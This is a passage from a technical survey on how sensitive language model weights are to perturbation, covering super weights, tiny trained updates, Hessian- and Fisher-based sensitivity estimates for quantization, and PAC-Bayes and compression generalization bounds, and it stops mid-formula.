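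Without its super weight, Llama-7B assigns far more probability to common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the model without the weight ranks "the" first, at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues restored the enormous activation but left the weight at zero, average accuracy recovered to about 50%, so losing the activation explains only part of the damage.

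*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test on five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues published. ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice science questions, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
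| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

These changes are small compared with the noise in even a mild noise test. The largest weights in the relevant OLMo-1B matrices are about 0.83, so setting two of them to zero changes the weights by at most 1.2 in Euclidean norm. Adding random noise with σ = 0.001 to all 1.28 billion weights changes them by about 36, at least 30 times as much. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, kept its benchmark scores under noise with the same σ.

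In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues set the two largest weights in these matrices to zero, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that magnitude alone does not identify super weights. They did not look for activation spikes in those five models, which may therefore have super weights elsewhere.

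Training only a few sensitive weights can damage a model as much as removing them, even when the training is meant to improve it. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B on science questions, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%. The paper describes the selection of the top-ranked weights inconsistently, by magnitude in one place and by activation spikes in another, and the random comparison is a single run.

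Some larger components are similarly critical. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* finds that these models contain a very small number of experts whose removal sharply harms the model. However, removing a whole expert is a much larger change than removing a single weight.

### Very small trained updates

Small chosen changes can also raise a score. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted just 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes, in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it to only 83%.

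The method, TinyLoRA, takes the two largest singular components of each weight matrix and recombines them according to fixed random patterns. The 13 trained numbers set the strength of each pattern, not the values of individual weights. Many matrices share these numbers, so in this model they can alter all 196 matrices in the attention and feedforward layers. If each matrix changes by a length of 1, the total change has a length of √196, or 14. The size of the change therefore can't be inferred from the count of trained numbers, and Morris and colleagues do not report it.

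The result shows that influential directions can be easy to find. Recombining two singular components takes four numbers per matrix, or 784 for the whole model. A random 13-dimensional slice of this space was enough to change the score. When random noise is added to all 7.6 billion weights, almost none of its length lies in those 784 dimensions.

The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. In a second experiment with the same model, the untrained score on GSM8K, taken from another study, was already 88.2%, and training 13 numbers raised it to 91.8%. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trained. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems before, and that the training may mostly change the style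 of the answers, for example by making them longer. A tiny update can bring out an ability that a model already has rather than teach it a new one.

With so few numbers to adjust, researchers can explore settings broadly instead of following a gradient. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tried this on ten models from four families. Their method tests a setting, records the share of problems the model solves, and fits a statistical model that predicts which setting to try next. Adjusting up to four numbers this way matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning. On models with 7 to 8 billion weights, scored on their most likely answer, the search overtook reinforcement learning's final accuracy after about 2,000 generated solutions on average, compared with 101,000 for reinforcement learning. The same kind of search could measure sensitivity without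 gradients by looking for settings that lower a score.

Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, show that a tiny update can also cause unintended damage. They used TinyLoRA to make a robot-control model with 7 billion weights carry objects higher. They trained 256 numbers on two tasks with an evolutionary search. On those tasks, the robot then carried objects at least 120 mm higher and succeeded 92% of the time, but on eight other tasks its success rate fell from 96% to 24%. When they trained only eight numbers with reinforcement learning, the height rose by about 4 mm, but success on the eight other tasks still fell to 64%.

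Scaling down the update avoided most of this damage. One update of 256 numbers raised the carrying height by 65 mm and reduced success on the other tasks to 54%. Scaled to 60% of its size, the update still raised the height by 32 mm, and success on the other tasks was 93%. Tcheng and Zhu also measure the Frobenius norm of each update, so they can compare updates of the same size that have different numbers of trained values. The norm is a better basis for comparing sensitivity than the number of trained values.

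### The case for worst-case analysis

Random noise moves every weight only slightly, including a super weight. Noise with σ = 0.001 typically changes a weight of 0.8 by about 0.1%, while removing the weight changes it by 100%. A model can therefore pass any number of noise tests and still fail when one stored number is wrong. An attacker could cause such an error without access to the training process. Tsai and colleagues point to attacks that flip individual bits in a computer's memory, and a hardware fault could have the same effect by accident. A worst-case limit covers all of these changes, including those nobody has thought to test.

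Super weights also limit how much a better proof can improve the bound. Suppose that setting a weight of size 1 to zero moves the logits by 20. Any valid Lipschitz constant for a region that includes this change must then be at least 20. For an answer with a margin of 1, the theorem therefore guarantees safety only up to a distance of 1 / (1.41 × 20), or 0.035. Noise with σ = 0.001 on 7 billion weights has a length of 84, about 2,400 times as much. Even the smallest valid constant would give a limit far below the noise that the model tolerates, because the limit has to cover changes to the super weight.

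People who compress models can avoid making that change, because they know their rounding rule and can leave the critical weights alone. Yu and colleagues stored the super weight precisely and clipped other unusually large weights, which made simple rounding work better. A worst-case limit for the remaining changes could be much more useful, but it protects the model only if the list of critical weights is complete. In Llama-7B, a list of the largest weights would have included thousands that hardly matter, and a short enough list would have omitted the super weight.

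## Estimates from gradients and curvature

A model's derivatives at its trained weights predict the effect of every small weight change without testing each one, whereas a search has to try many changes to find a harmful one.

### The second-order expansion

Let the vector δ list the change in each weight. If the changes are small,

change in loss ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient g contains the slope of the loss along each weight. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change. For one weight with a slope of 0.1 and a second derivative of 4, the formula predicts that raising the weight by 0.5 raises the loss by 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and that lowering it by 0.5 raises the loss by −0.05 + 0.5 = 0.45.

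*RTAQ* (2026) explains that quantization methods usually drop the first-order term because training brings the average slope of the loss close to zero. Gradients for individual texts can still be large and cancel out in the average over the training data, and training does not bring the slopes of the logits or margins close to zero. A small perturbation therefore changes the margin of a particular answer roughly in proportion to the perturbation's size, but changes the average loss roughly in proportion to the square of that size.

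### Finding the worst direction

A small perturbation δ moves the logits by about Jδ, where J is their Jacobian with respect to the weights. The largest singular value of J is the local worst case, the fastest rate at which any perturbation can move the logits for a given text. With 7 billion weights and 100,000 logits, J has 7 × 10^14 entries, too many to store. *Power iteration* finds the largest singular value without writing J down:

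1. Start with a random weight change v of length 1.
2. Calculate Jv, the rate at which the logits move along v.
3. Multiply the result by Jᵀ, which takes one backward pass through the network.
4. Rescale the result to length 1 and repeat from step 2.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of its singular value. If the singular values are 3 and 1, the first part grows by a factor of 9 relative to the second in each round, and by a factor of 729 after three rounds. The length of Jv is then close to 3. This length cannot exceed the largest singular value, so stopping too early underestimates the worst case. Evans and Tanner used power iteration for ResNet18 and a similar linear approximation for Phi-2.

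The same method finds the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the gradient is zero and the largest eigenvalue is λ, a perturbation of length s raises the loss by at most about ½λs². This limit comes from the second-order expansion of the loss, so it holds only where the omitted terms are negligible. *HeRo-Q* (2026) derives a similar limit from the same expansion but describes it as a strict bound on the damage from quantization.

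Power iteration is slow to find the top eigenvector when the largest eigenvalues are close together. If the top two are 1,000 and 990, the second eigenvector still has 37% of its original weight relative to the first after 100 rounds. By then the estimated curvature lies between 990 and 1,000, so it is within 1% of the top eigenvalue long before the direction is accurate.

### The average effect of random noise

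Random noise with standard deviation σ on every weight is equally strong in all directions. The gradient term averages to zero, and each eigenvalue adds half the noise variance times itself. The average rise in loss is therefore

½ × σ² × trace(H),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues.

Two models can have the same curvature trace but very different worst-case sensitivity. For example, a model with 1,000 weights might have a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 0.01 in each of the other 999. Its trace is 1,009.99, so its average curvature is about 1.01. A perturbation of length 0.1 raises the loss by 5 in the direction of highest curvature, but by only about 0.005 on average in a random direction. If the curvature equaled that average in every direction, the trace and the average effect of random noise would be the same, but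 the worst perturbation of that length would also raise the loss by only about 0.005.

The damage also varies widely around its average from one random draw to the next. In the first model, a single direction accounts for 99% of the trace, so the damage depends almost entirely on how far the noise moves the weights along that direction. Half of all draws do less than 46% of the average damage, and one in a hundred does more than 6.5 times the average.

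Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over a few random vectors v, whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average approaches the trace as the number of vectors grows. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the vector (1, 1) gives 7 and (1, −1) gives 3, and their average, 5, is the trace. Computing Hv takes two backward passes. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues, 2026) used only 10 random vectors per layer.

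### Curvature and changes in the output distribution

We can measure how far a changed model departs from the original by expanding the KL divergence between their output distributions instead of the loss. Toftrup, Federici and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization*, point out that the first-order term of this expansion is exactly zero. The divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the unchanged model minimizes it whether or not training has finished.

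The Hessian of this divergence is the *Fisher information matrix*. To estimate it, one samples tokens from the model's own predictions, computes the gradient of each token's log-probability, and averages the products of the gradient entries. In the four-weight example, the probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%, so the curvature of the divergence with respect to the margin is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. The perturbation reduces the margin by 0.5, so the predicted divergence is ½ × 0.197 × 0.5² = 0.025, compared with an actual value of 0.026.

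The Hessian of the ordinary loss is the Fisher matrix plus a term that depends on the model's prediction errors. This term averages to zero if the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the next tokens. A common shortcut, the *empirical Fisher*, uses gradients for the actual next tokens instead of tokens drawn from the model, so it can differ from the true Fisher matrix when the model's predictions do not match the data.

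Even for one layer, the Fisher matrix is too big to store. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has about 2.8 × 10^14 entries. The gradient for one token is the outer product of the gradient g with respect to the layer's output and the layer's input x. If x and g are independent, the Fisher matrix can be built from two much smaller matrices, the average of xxᵀ and the average of ggᵀ. Together they have 34 million entries, and the product of their traces is the trace of the full matrix. The two matrices correspond to the two kinds of unused capacity, since a direction has low curvature if the inputs rarely contain it or the later layers hardly respond to it.

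Toftrup and colleagues compared several error measures across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B after rounding its weights and activations to 4 bits. The squared error in a layer's output correlated only weakly with the divergence in the model's predictions. Weighting the output error by an approximate Fisher matrix strengthened the correlation.

### Deciding which layers need more bits

Quantization methods use these estimates to divide a limited number of bits among layers. *FAMPWQ* (2026) reports that layer sensitivity varies by orders of magnitude within one language model. A typical method scores each layer at each possible precision by multiplying the trace of the layer's Hessian by the squared rounding error. It then chooses the combination of precisions that has the lowest total score among those that fit in memory.

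Suppose two layers of equal size have scores of 1 and 0.01 at 4 bits. Adding a bit roughly halves the rounding error, which divides the score by four, and removing a bit multiplies it by four. Using 5 bits for the first layer and 3 for the second takes the same memory but lowers the total score from 1.01 to 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

Many methods estimate curvature from a layer's inputs alone. *KronQ* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the gradients at the layer's outputs, which requires one backward pass. The query, key and value matrices of a layer share the same input, so a score based only on inputs ranks them equally, although changes to each may affect later layers very differently.

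Lee and colleagues tested both scores on Llama-2-7B, starting with every matrix at 2 bits and a perplexity of 8.19. The second feedforward matrix ranked as most sensitive under the score with gradients, and raising it to 3 bits in every layer lowered perplexity to 7.21. A different feedforward matrix ranked first under the score without gradients, and raising it instead lowered perplexity to 7.40. Both upgrades added the same amount of memory because the matrices are the same size. After three upgrades, the upgraded matrices were the same under both scores, and perplexity was 6.38.

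HosseinpourFardi and colleagues found that choosing precisions by a Hessian score worked well for attention but failed elsewhere. For GPT-2's attention matrices at 3.5 bits or more, the resulting perplexity was on average within 0.17 of that from a much more compute-intensive method, which measured the damage from rounding each layer separately. Without rounding, perplexity was 24.4. On GPT-2's feedforward matrices, the score did worse than giving every matrix the same precision.

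| Average bits | Same for all | Hessian score | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.7 | 120.7 | 46.2 |
| 4 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 26.2 |

The compute-heavy method usually gave the first feedforward matrix of each layer more bits than the second. The Hessian score could hardly reflect this pattern, because it used one trace for both matrices. It also measured damage to each block's output rather than to the model's predictions, so the result does not show that the Hessian of the full loss would fail. However, using separate traces did not improve results in a test that also included the attention matrices.

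A rule that adds or subtracts a fixed number of bits for each type of matrix, without estimating sensitivity, did even better. With nearly all of Mistral-7B's weights rounded to an average of 4.5 bits, it gave a perplexity of 6.93, compared with 7.16 for the Hessian score and 6.64 for the unrounded model. All these comparisons use a single random seed.

*Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) argues that no single number per layer captures how the layer's activations are distributed, including rare very large values. Adding up layer scores also leaves out interactions between errors. For example, query and key errors multiply each other in the attention scores. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues show that for independent rounding errors, treating the matrices separately gives the right average damage in the second-order expansion but underestimates how much the damage varies.

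### Tracing rounding errors through GPT-2

A layer-by-layer estimate can also use measurements from the running model. Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, does this for the rounding errors that occur when a model with fixed weights runs at low precision. The estimate has the form

relative output error ≲ u × Σ (Mᵢ / ‖X‖) × (1 + ρᵢ₊₁)⋯(1 + ρₘ).

Here u is the relative rounding error of a single operation, ‖X‖ is the size of the final output, and Mᵢ measures the new error from layer i. The remaining factors are upper bounds on how much later layers amplify that error through the residual stream, where ρ is the norm of a layer's Jacobian without its residual connection. If every ρ is 0.5, an error from the first of 12 layers has about 86 times the weight in the bound of an equal error from the last.

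Mᵢ is a sum of contributions from attention, LayerNorm and the layer's other operations. The attention part grows with the steepness of softmax and the sizes of the queries, keys and values. The LayerNorm part is large when a vector has a large norm but its entries are all close to their mean. Budzinskiy and colleagues found a similar weakness.

Baek ran GPT-2 18 times, using two low-precision formats, three text lengths and three random seeds. Each run compared the low-precision model with the same model at 32-bit precision on 96 passages. The estimated error correlated positively with the observed mismatch in all 18 runs, with an average correlation of 0.370. A correlation of that size accounts for about 14% of the variation between passages. Without the amplification factors, the average correlation was 0.206, and including them raised the correlation in 17 of the runs.

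To test the ranking of layers, Baek took the eight passages with the largest mismatch in each run and replaced one low-precision layer at a time with its 32-bit version. The rank correlation between the layers' predicted and measured importance averaged 0.362. The estimate ordered 64% of layer pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and about half of its top three layers were among the true top three, compared with a quarter by chance.

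Even this modest ranking helped prevent the largest errors. Baek used it during training to choose layers in which to increase the small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance. The largest mismatch averaged 0.0031 over three seeds, compared with 0.0085 when the layers were chosen at random, but the final mismatch was only 3% lower.

These experiments don't test weight perturbations, which would create new errors of a different size in each layer. The amplification factors would still apply, but they are based on the assumption that errors along the residual stream and through the layer always add up, as in norm-based proofs. Baek also replaces some quantities with approximations that are easier to compute, and does not present the result as a guarantee.

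### Theoretical bounds on curvature

*What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (2024) derives a formula for the Hessian of a single attention layer and finds that the value matrix has curvature much like that of an ordinary feedforward layer, but the query and key matrices do not. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to a whole block with one attention head, a feedforward layer, residual connections and normalisation.

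Their bound on attention's curvature depends on ‖X‖, the spectral norm of the matrix of token vectors. It grows as the sixth power of ‖X‖ for the query and key matrices and as the fourth power for the value matrix, so doubling ‖X‖ raises the bounds by factors of up to 64 and 16. If 1,000 token vectors each have length 64, ‖X‖ lies between 64 and 2,024, depending on how similar the vectors are, and its sixth power lies between 7 × 10^10 and 7 × 10^19.

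Petrov and colleagues suggest that curvature may decrease for long texts, because some terms in the bound shrink with the cube of the number of tokens. But if the token vectors keep the same length, the sixth power of ‖X‖ can grow with the cube of the number of tokens and cancel this effect. Their formulas matched automatic differentiation to within floating-point precision. This confirms the derivative formulas, but does not show how close the bounds are to the true curvature.

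*On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers* (2023) proves that the norm of the Hessian of a shallow transformer with random weights is very likely to be at most a constant divided by the square root of the width. The proof relies on random weights, so it does not give the curvature of a trained language model.

### Cheap measures for large models

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 4.9 × 10^19 entries. Power iteration can estimate the Hessian's largest eigenvalue without storing these entries, but it can take hundreds of iterations, and the fast attention code used in large models often can't compute second derivatives. Most studies of this eigenvalue have therefore used models with about 10 million weights, according to Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*.

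One proposed measure, *critical sharpness*, requires only the direction of the next training step. To find it, one tries larger and larger learning rates in that direction until the loss rises, then narrows down the smallest learning rate η at which this happens. The critical sharpness is 2/η, and finding it takes five or six forward passes.

For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, this gives an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the square of the gradient's component along its direction. The average can't exceed the largest eigenvalue but can be far below it. In the example where one curvature is 1,000 and the other 999 are each 0.01, the average is 1,000 if the gradient points in the sharp direction and 1.01 if the gradient is spread equally over all directions. Kalra and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which the smallest learning rate that made the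 loss rise was up to 20 times the limit implied by the largest eigenvalue.

In OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell early in training and then rose through the rest of pretraining and a later stage on more specialised data. Kalra and colleagues expected the rise because the learning rate was falling, which fits Rofin and colleagues' explanation of catastrophic overtraining.

The same measurement can show how far training on new data moves the model before its loss on the old data rises. For an update based mostly on mathematics data, OLMo-2's sharpness on its pretraining data was about ten times as high as on other tasks. Mixing in about 70% pretraining data allowed the largest step before the loss rose on any of the tasks.

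*MONA* (2026) uses a test that takes even less computation, but its results need careful interpretation. It measures how much the loss rises after a step of length 0.001 along the gradient, using 64 samples, and calls this rise sharpness. To first order, the rise is just 0.001 times the length of the gradient. After 500 training steps, the value was 0.00063 for one optimiser and 0.00072 for another. Curvature along the gradient would have to be above 1,000 to explain most of either value, so the difference may mean only that one gradient was longer.

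### Rescaling the weights

*The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) criticises Hessian-based measures because they depend on how the weights represent a function. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights a = b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function with zero loss. But the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a² + b², is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

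Adding the same absolute noise to each weight raises the loss 50 times as much in the second network. Curvature is therefore a valid measure of how sensitive these particular weights are to such noise, but a poor measure of how complex or robust the function is.

The discrepancy disappears when the noise is proportional to each weight's size. Changing each weight by about 1% raises the average loss by about 0.0001 in both networks. Rounding errors also grow in proportion to the weights if the spacing between rounded values does, so rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the product of the trace and the squared rounding error.

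Rescaling individual rows or columns can change the rounding error, because weights in the same group are rounded to values with the same spacing. Toftrup et al. and Lee et al. therefore choose an equivalent set of weights with a smaller rounding error. When Lee et al. left out their rescaling step, the perplexity of a 2-bit version of Llama-3-8B rose from 11.9 to 12.9. The exact weight symmetries of attention also create directions with zero curvature, at least 49,152 in each GPT-2 attention layer.

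### Larger changes

The second-order expansion is reliable only for small changes to the weights, and rounding them to a few bits may change them too much. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this by rounding Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*. The expansion predicted that the loss would rise by 0.0008, but it rose by 0.100, more than 100 times as much. They concluded that the rounded weights lay outside the region where the expansion is accurate.

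Their measurements suggest a different cause. They also moved the weights only part of the way towards the rounded values. If the loss is quadratic along this path, subtracting the gradient term from the change in loss and dividing by the square of the fraction moved should give the same number for every fraction.

| Fraction of the change | Gradient term | Rise in loss | Remainder ÷ fraction² |
|---|---|---|---|
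| 0.01 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000181 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000446 | 0.000273 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000892 | 0.00100 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.000892 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

The last column is nearly constant. The curvature measured from 1% of the change predicts a total rise of 0.093, within 7% of the actual value. The main error was in the estimated Hessian, which gave a curvature term of −0.00006 instead of about 0.09. The minus sign comes from Hu and colleagues' formula for the empirical Fisher, which should be positive for a loss. The size may be wrong because of averaging, since if each gradient is averaged over a 2,000-token text and the tokens' gradients are unrelated, squaring the average makes the term about 2,000 times too small.

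Hu and colleagues also argue that layers can't be scored separately, because the damage from rounding each layer alone does not add up to the damage from rounding them all. But at 4 bits the separate rises add up to 0.093, so interactions between layers account for only about 7% of the total.

Hu and colleagues instead add up the gradient at many points along the path from the original to the rounded weights. With 32 points, this predicted a rise of 0.1026 on a sample where the actual rise was 0.1024. One forward pass through the rounded model would measure the total directly, but the sum also shows how much each weight contributes. This method requires the rounded weights in advance, so they use it to correct a first attempt at quantization.

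The expansion can still fail badly at lower precision or in networks with abrupt changes in slope. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) constructs a function for which the Hessian at the trained weights leads to a poor choice of rounded weights when a better one exists. The extra loss grows with a sharpness parameter that doesn't appear in the Hessian. In GPT-2's attention layers, choosing precisions by Hessian score at an average of 3 bits gave a perplexity of 86.4, compared with 38.4 when every layer had 3 bits. An uneven allocation with that average must give at least one layer 2 bits, and HosseinpourFardi and colleagues found that giving every attention layer 2 bits raised perplexity above 5,000.

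## Guarantees that use properties of the trained model

Norm-product bounds hold for every weight change but are usually too loose to use. Noise tests, searches and curvature estimates describe a model's sensitivity more closely but don't provide guarantees. Several methods use measurements of the trained model in a proof. Most of the resulting guarantees cover average performance on new data, and only a few cover deliberately chosen weight changes.

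### The PAC-Bayes argument

A PAC-Bayes bound guarantees how well a model with random noise on its weights performs on unseen data. The argument has four steps:

1. Before looking at the training data, choose a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the weights. A common choice is a normal distribution around the starting weights with standard deviation σ.
2. Train the model, then add noise with the same σ to the trained weights.
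3. Measure the average loss of the noisy model on the training data.
4. Add a penalty for the KL divergence between the distribution of the noisy weights and the prior. If training moved the weights by a distance D, this divergence is D² / (2σ²).

For a loss between 0 and 1 and m training examples, the noisy model satisfies

loss on new data ≤ loss on training data + √((D²/(2σ²) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)),

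where δ is the probability that an unlucky sample of training data makes the guarantee fail.

Suppose m is 100,000, D is 10 and δ is 5%. If the model has an error rate of 10% under noise of σ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.158, so the error rate on new data is at most 25.8%. A model that tolerates only σ = 0.03 has a penalty of 0.527. At σ = 0.01 the penalty exceeds 1, and the guarantee is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true of any model. Tolerance to noise therefore makes the guarantee stronger, because the same distance from the prior adds a smaller penalty when σ is larger.

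The guarantee bounds an average over the noise, so it does not cover chosen perturbations, such as setting a super weight to zero. The smoothing guarantee of Chen and colleagues covers chosen perturbations, but only those much smaller than the noise.

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network by searching for the noise distribution that made the bound smallest, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Like many later bounds, theirs covers only the network with noise added to its weights. Extending it to the trained model requires a limit on how much the noise changes the outputs, which is why Neyshabur and colleagues needed the norm product.

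### From the noisy model to the trained one

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, fine-tune models on multiple-choice tasks so that typos or distracting text in a question push less probability towards wrong answers. A PAC-Bayes theorem bounds this misplaced probability for the noisy model, counting mainly questions whose margin is below a safety buffer γ. The paper gives two conditions under which the guarantee extends to the model without noise.

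The extension works if the noise almost always shifts every answer's score by at most γ/2. Margins then change by at most γ. Any question that the trained model gets wrong therefore has a margin of at most γ in the noisy model, where the theorem counts it. The first condition ensures this with a global Lipschitz bound K on how the scores depend on the weights:

K × σ × (√d + √(2 ln(1/ρ))) ≤ γ/2.

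Here d is the number of trained weights and ρ is the probability that the noise is longer than the formula allows. The second condition is local and replaces K with G, the largest gradient length of any score at the trained weights, over all the inputs in question.

Suppose d is 7 billion, γ is 1 and ρ is 1%. A global bound of K = 1,000,000, which is small for a norm product, allows noise of up to σ = 6 × 10⁻¹². If the largest gradient norm is G = 10, the local condition allows up to σ = 6 × 10⁻⁷, 100,000 times as much. But the local condition leaves out curvature, so it gives a proof only when combined with a separate bound on curvature.

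Both conditions are stricter than random noise requires, because they treat the whole length of the noise, about σ√d, as if it pointed along the gradient. To first order, noise typically shifts a score by only about G × σ. A standard bound for normally distributed shifts would allow σ = 0.008 even for a million scores at once, which is about 13,500 times what the local condition allows. The linear approximation may fail for noise that large, but the comparison shows how a proof about random noise can become too strict by assuming the worst direction.

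Such small noise also makes the PAC-Bayes penalty very large. One of Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning runs moved the weights by 0.25. If the noise and the prior both have σ = 6 × 10⁻⁷, the KL divergence for that run is about 87 billion. With four answer options, the guarantee from FragileFlow's theorem would then be non-vacuous only with at least 2.8 trillion examples per option.

Li and colleagues say the conditions are sufficient but do not hold automatically, and they report no numerical guarantee. Their experiments use LoRA, which reduces d by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. They also penalise changes in the predictions under weight noise. For language models, this penalty brought a larger gain in accuracy on the worst-handled answer option. The full guarantee would cover this same accuracy, for one fixed way of altering the questions.

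### Choosing a soft rank for each matrix

Norm-based generalisation bounds apply to the trained model itself, without added noise. They limit the gap between its average loss on the training data and on new data, based on how many noticeably different models are possible given the norms of the weight matrices. Earlier bounds for transformers contain a factor that can grow as C^L, where L is the number of layers and C limits how much one layer enlarges an error. With C = 2 and 24 layers, C^L is about 16.8 million. The bounds are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so offsetting that factor would take about 280 trillion times as many examples.

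*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) reduces this factor by using the sum of each trained matrix's singular values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 2. The sum is the rank at p = 0 and the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2. In between, it acts as a soft rank in which small singular values count for less. For singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01, the sum is 3 at p = 0, 4.3 at p = 0.5 and 101 at p = 2.

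Their proof splits each matrix into its large and small singular components. It covers the large ones with a grid of possible values. If later layers can amplify an error by C^L, the grid has to be finer, but this only adds digits to each value, so the size of the description grows with the logarithm of C^L. For the small components the proof uses the Frobenius norm, and there the amplification enters as a power. The best split gives a factor of

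C^(Lp/(p + 2)).

In the 24-layer example, this is 1 at p = 0, 256 at p = 1 and 4,096 at p = 2. A low p is not always best, because a matrix with many tiny singular values has a high rank. The theorem holds for all values of p at once, so we can choose the best p for each matrix after training.

If we know only that the spectral norms are bounded, the improved dependence on depth reduces the leading factor for 24 layers of width 4,096 from about 8 trillion in one earlier bound to about 20,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Even with this improvement, the factor divided by the square root of the number of examples drops below 1 only after about 400 million examples.

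Sakai and Imaizumi also compared the leading factors on public BERT models of different sizes. Their factor grew more slowly than the earlier one as the models became deeper or wider. They divided each curve by its own value for the smallest model, so the comparison shows growth rates but not which bound is lower. The theorem covers a simpler transformer, with one attention head per layer and no residual connections, so they do not treat the results as numerical guarantees for BERT. The theorem also covers only the average loss, not how far a given weight change moves an output.

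### A transformer built to be flat

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) applies PAC-Bayes to a transformer with hand-set weights. The transformer's input is a string of T bits, and its output is a weighted sum of ω parity checks, each testing whether the number of ones among D chosen bits is even. The first attention layer averages the D bits of each check. This average can take only D + 1 values, and a feedforward layer maps each one to even or odd. A second attention layer adds up the results.

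The trace of the loss Hessian for this transformer is at most a constant times ω × D³, so low-degree functions with few checks have flat solutions. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to the weights raises the loss by about half of σ² times the trace, plus a remainder for changes in curvature as the weights move. The final bound adds this rise to a PAC-Bayes penalty based on the norm of the weights. A larger σ increases the rise but reduces the penalty, so Lintilhac and Shaikh choose the σ that gives the lowest total.

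The extension of the bound to trained models assumes an idealised learner that fits the training data perfectly, with a weight norm and average curvature under noise no larger than those of the hand-built transformer. Training with penalties on both quantities does not ensure this, because it can lower one while raising the other. In tests on small transformers, though, both were about 100 times lower than in the hand-built version. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound can directly use the values measured in a trained model, so the hand-built transformer is more useful for predicting which functions will be hard to learn.

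The remainder determines whether the bound is useful. For 10 two-bit checks and 20-bit inputs, the bound becomes non-vacuous at 8,192 training examples if the remainder is estimated from measurements of the hand-built transformer under noise. With the proved limit on the remainder, it needs about 2 billion examples, although only about 1 million different 20-bit inputs exist. The useful version therefore depends on an estimate from a handful of random functions. It covers noisy copies of small transformers without normalisation, provided that the assumption about the learner holds.

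Lintilhac and Shaikh also apply the bound to the parity of all T bits. The bound on the model's error grows in proportion to T if the model writes down every intermediate result, and exponentially if it answers in a single pass.

### Short descriptions of language models

A model that tolerates rounding takes fewer bits to describe, and a short description can replace noise in the PAC-Bayes argument. If a code chosen in advance describes the model in B bits, then

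loss on new data ≤ loss on training data + √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the guarantee adds 0.06 to the loss for a 100-bit description and 5.9 for a million-bit description, which makes it vacuous in the second case. These *compression bounds* apply to the compressed model itself, without added noise.

The best earlier bounds for large language models used 4 bits per weight. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training process instead of the weights. A student model proposes training texts, and a teacher trained on real data selects the ones the student learns from. The description records only the selections, which take few bits when the two models nearly agree. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the description takes about 1 bit per weight.

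Their bound on the loss per token is the training loss plus

c × ln V + (Σ + √2) × √c,

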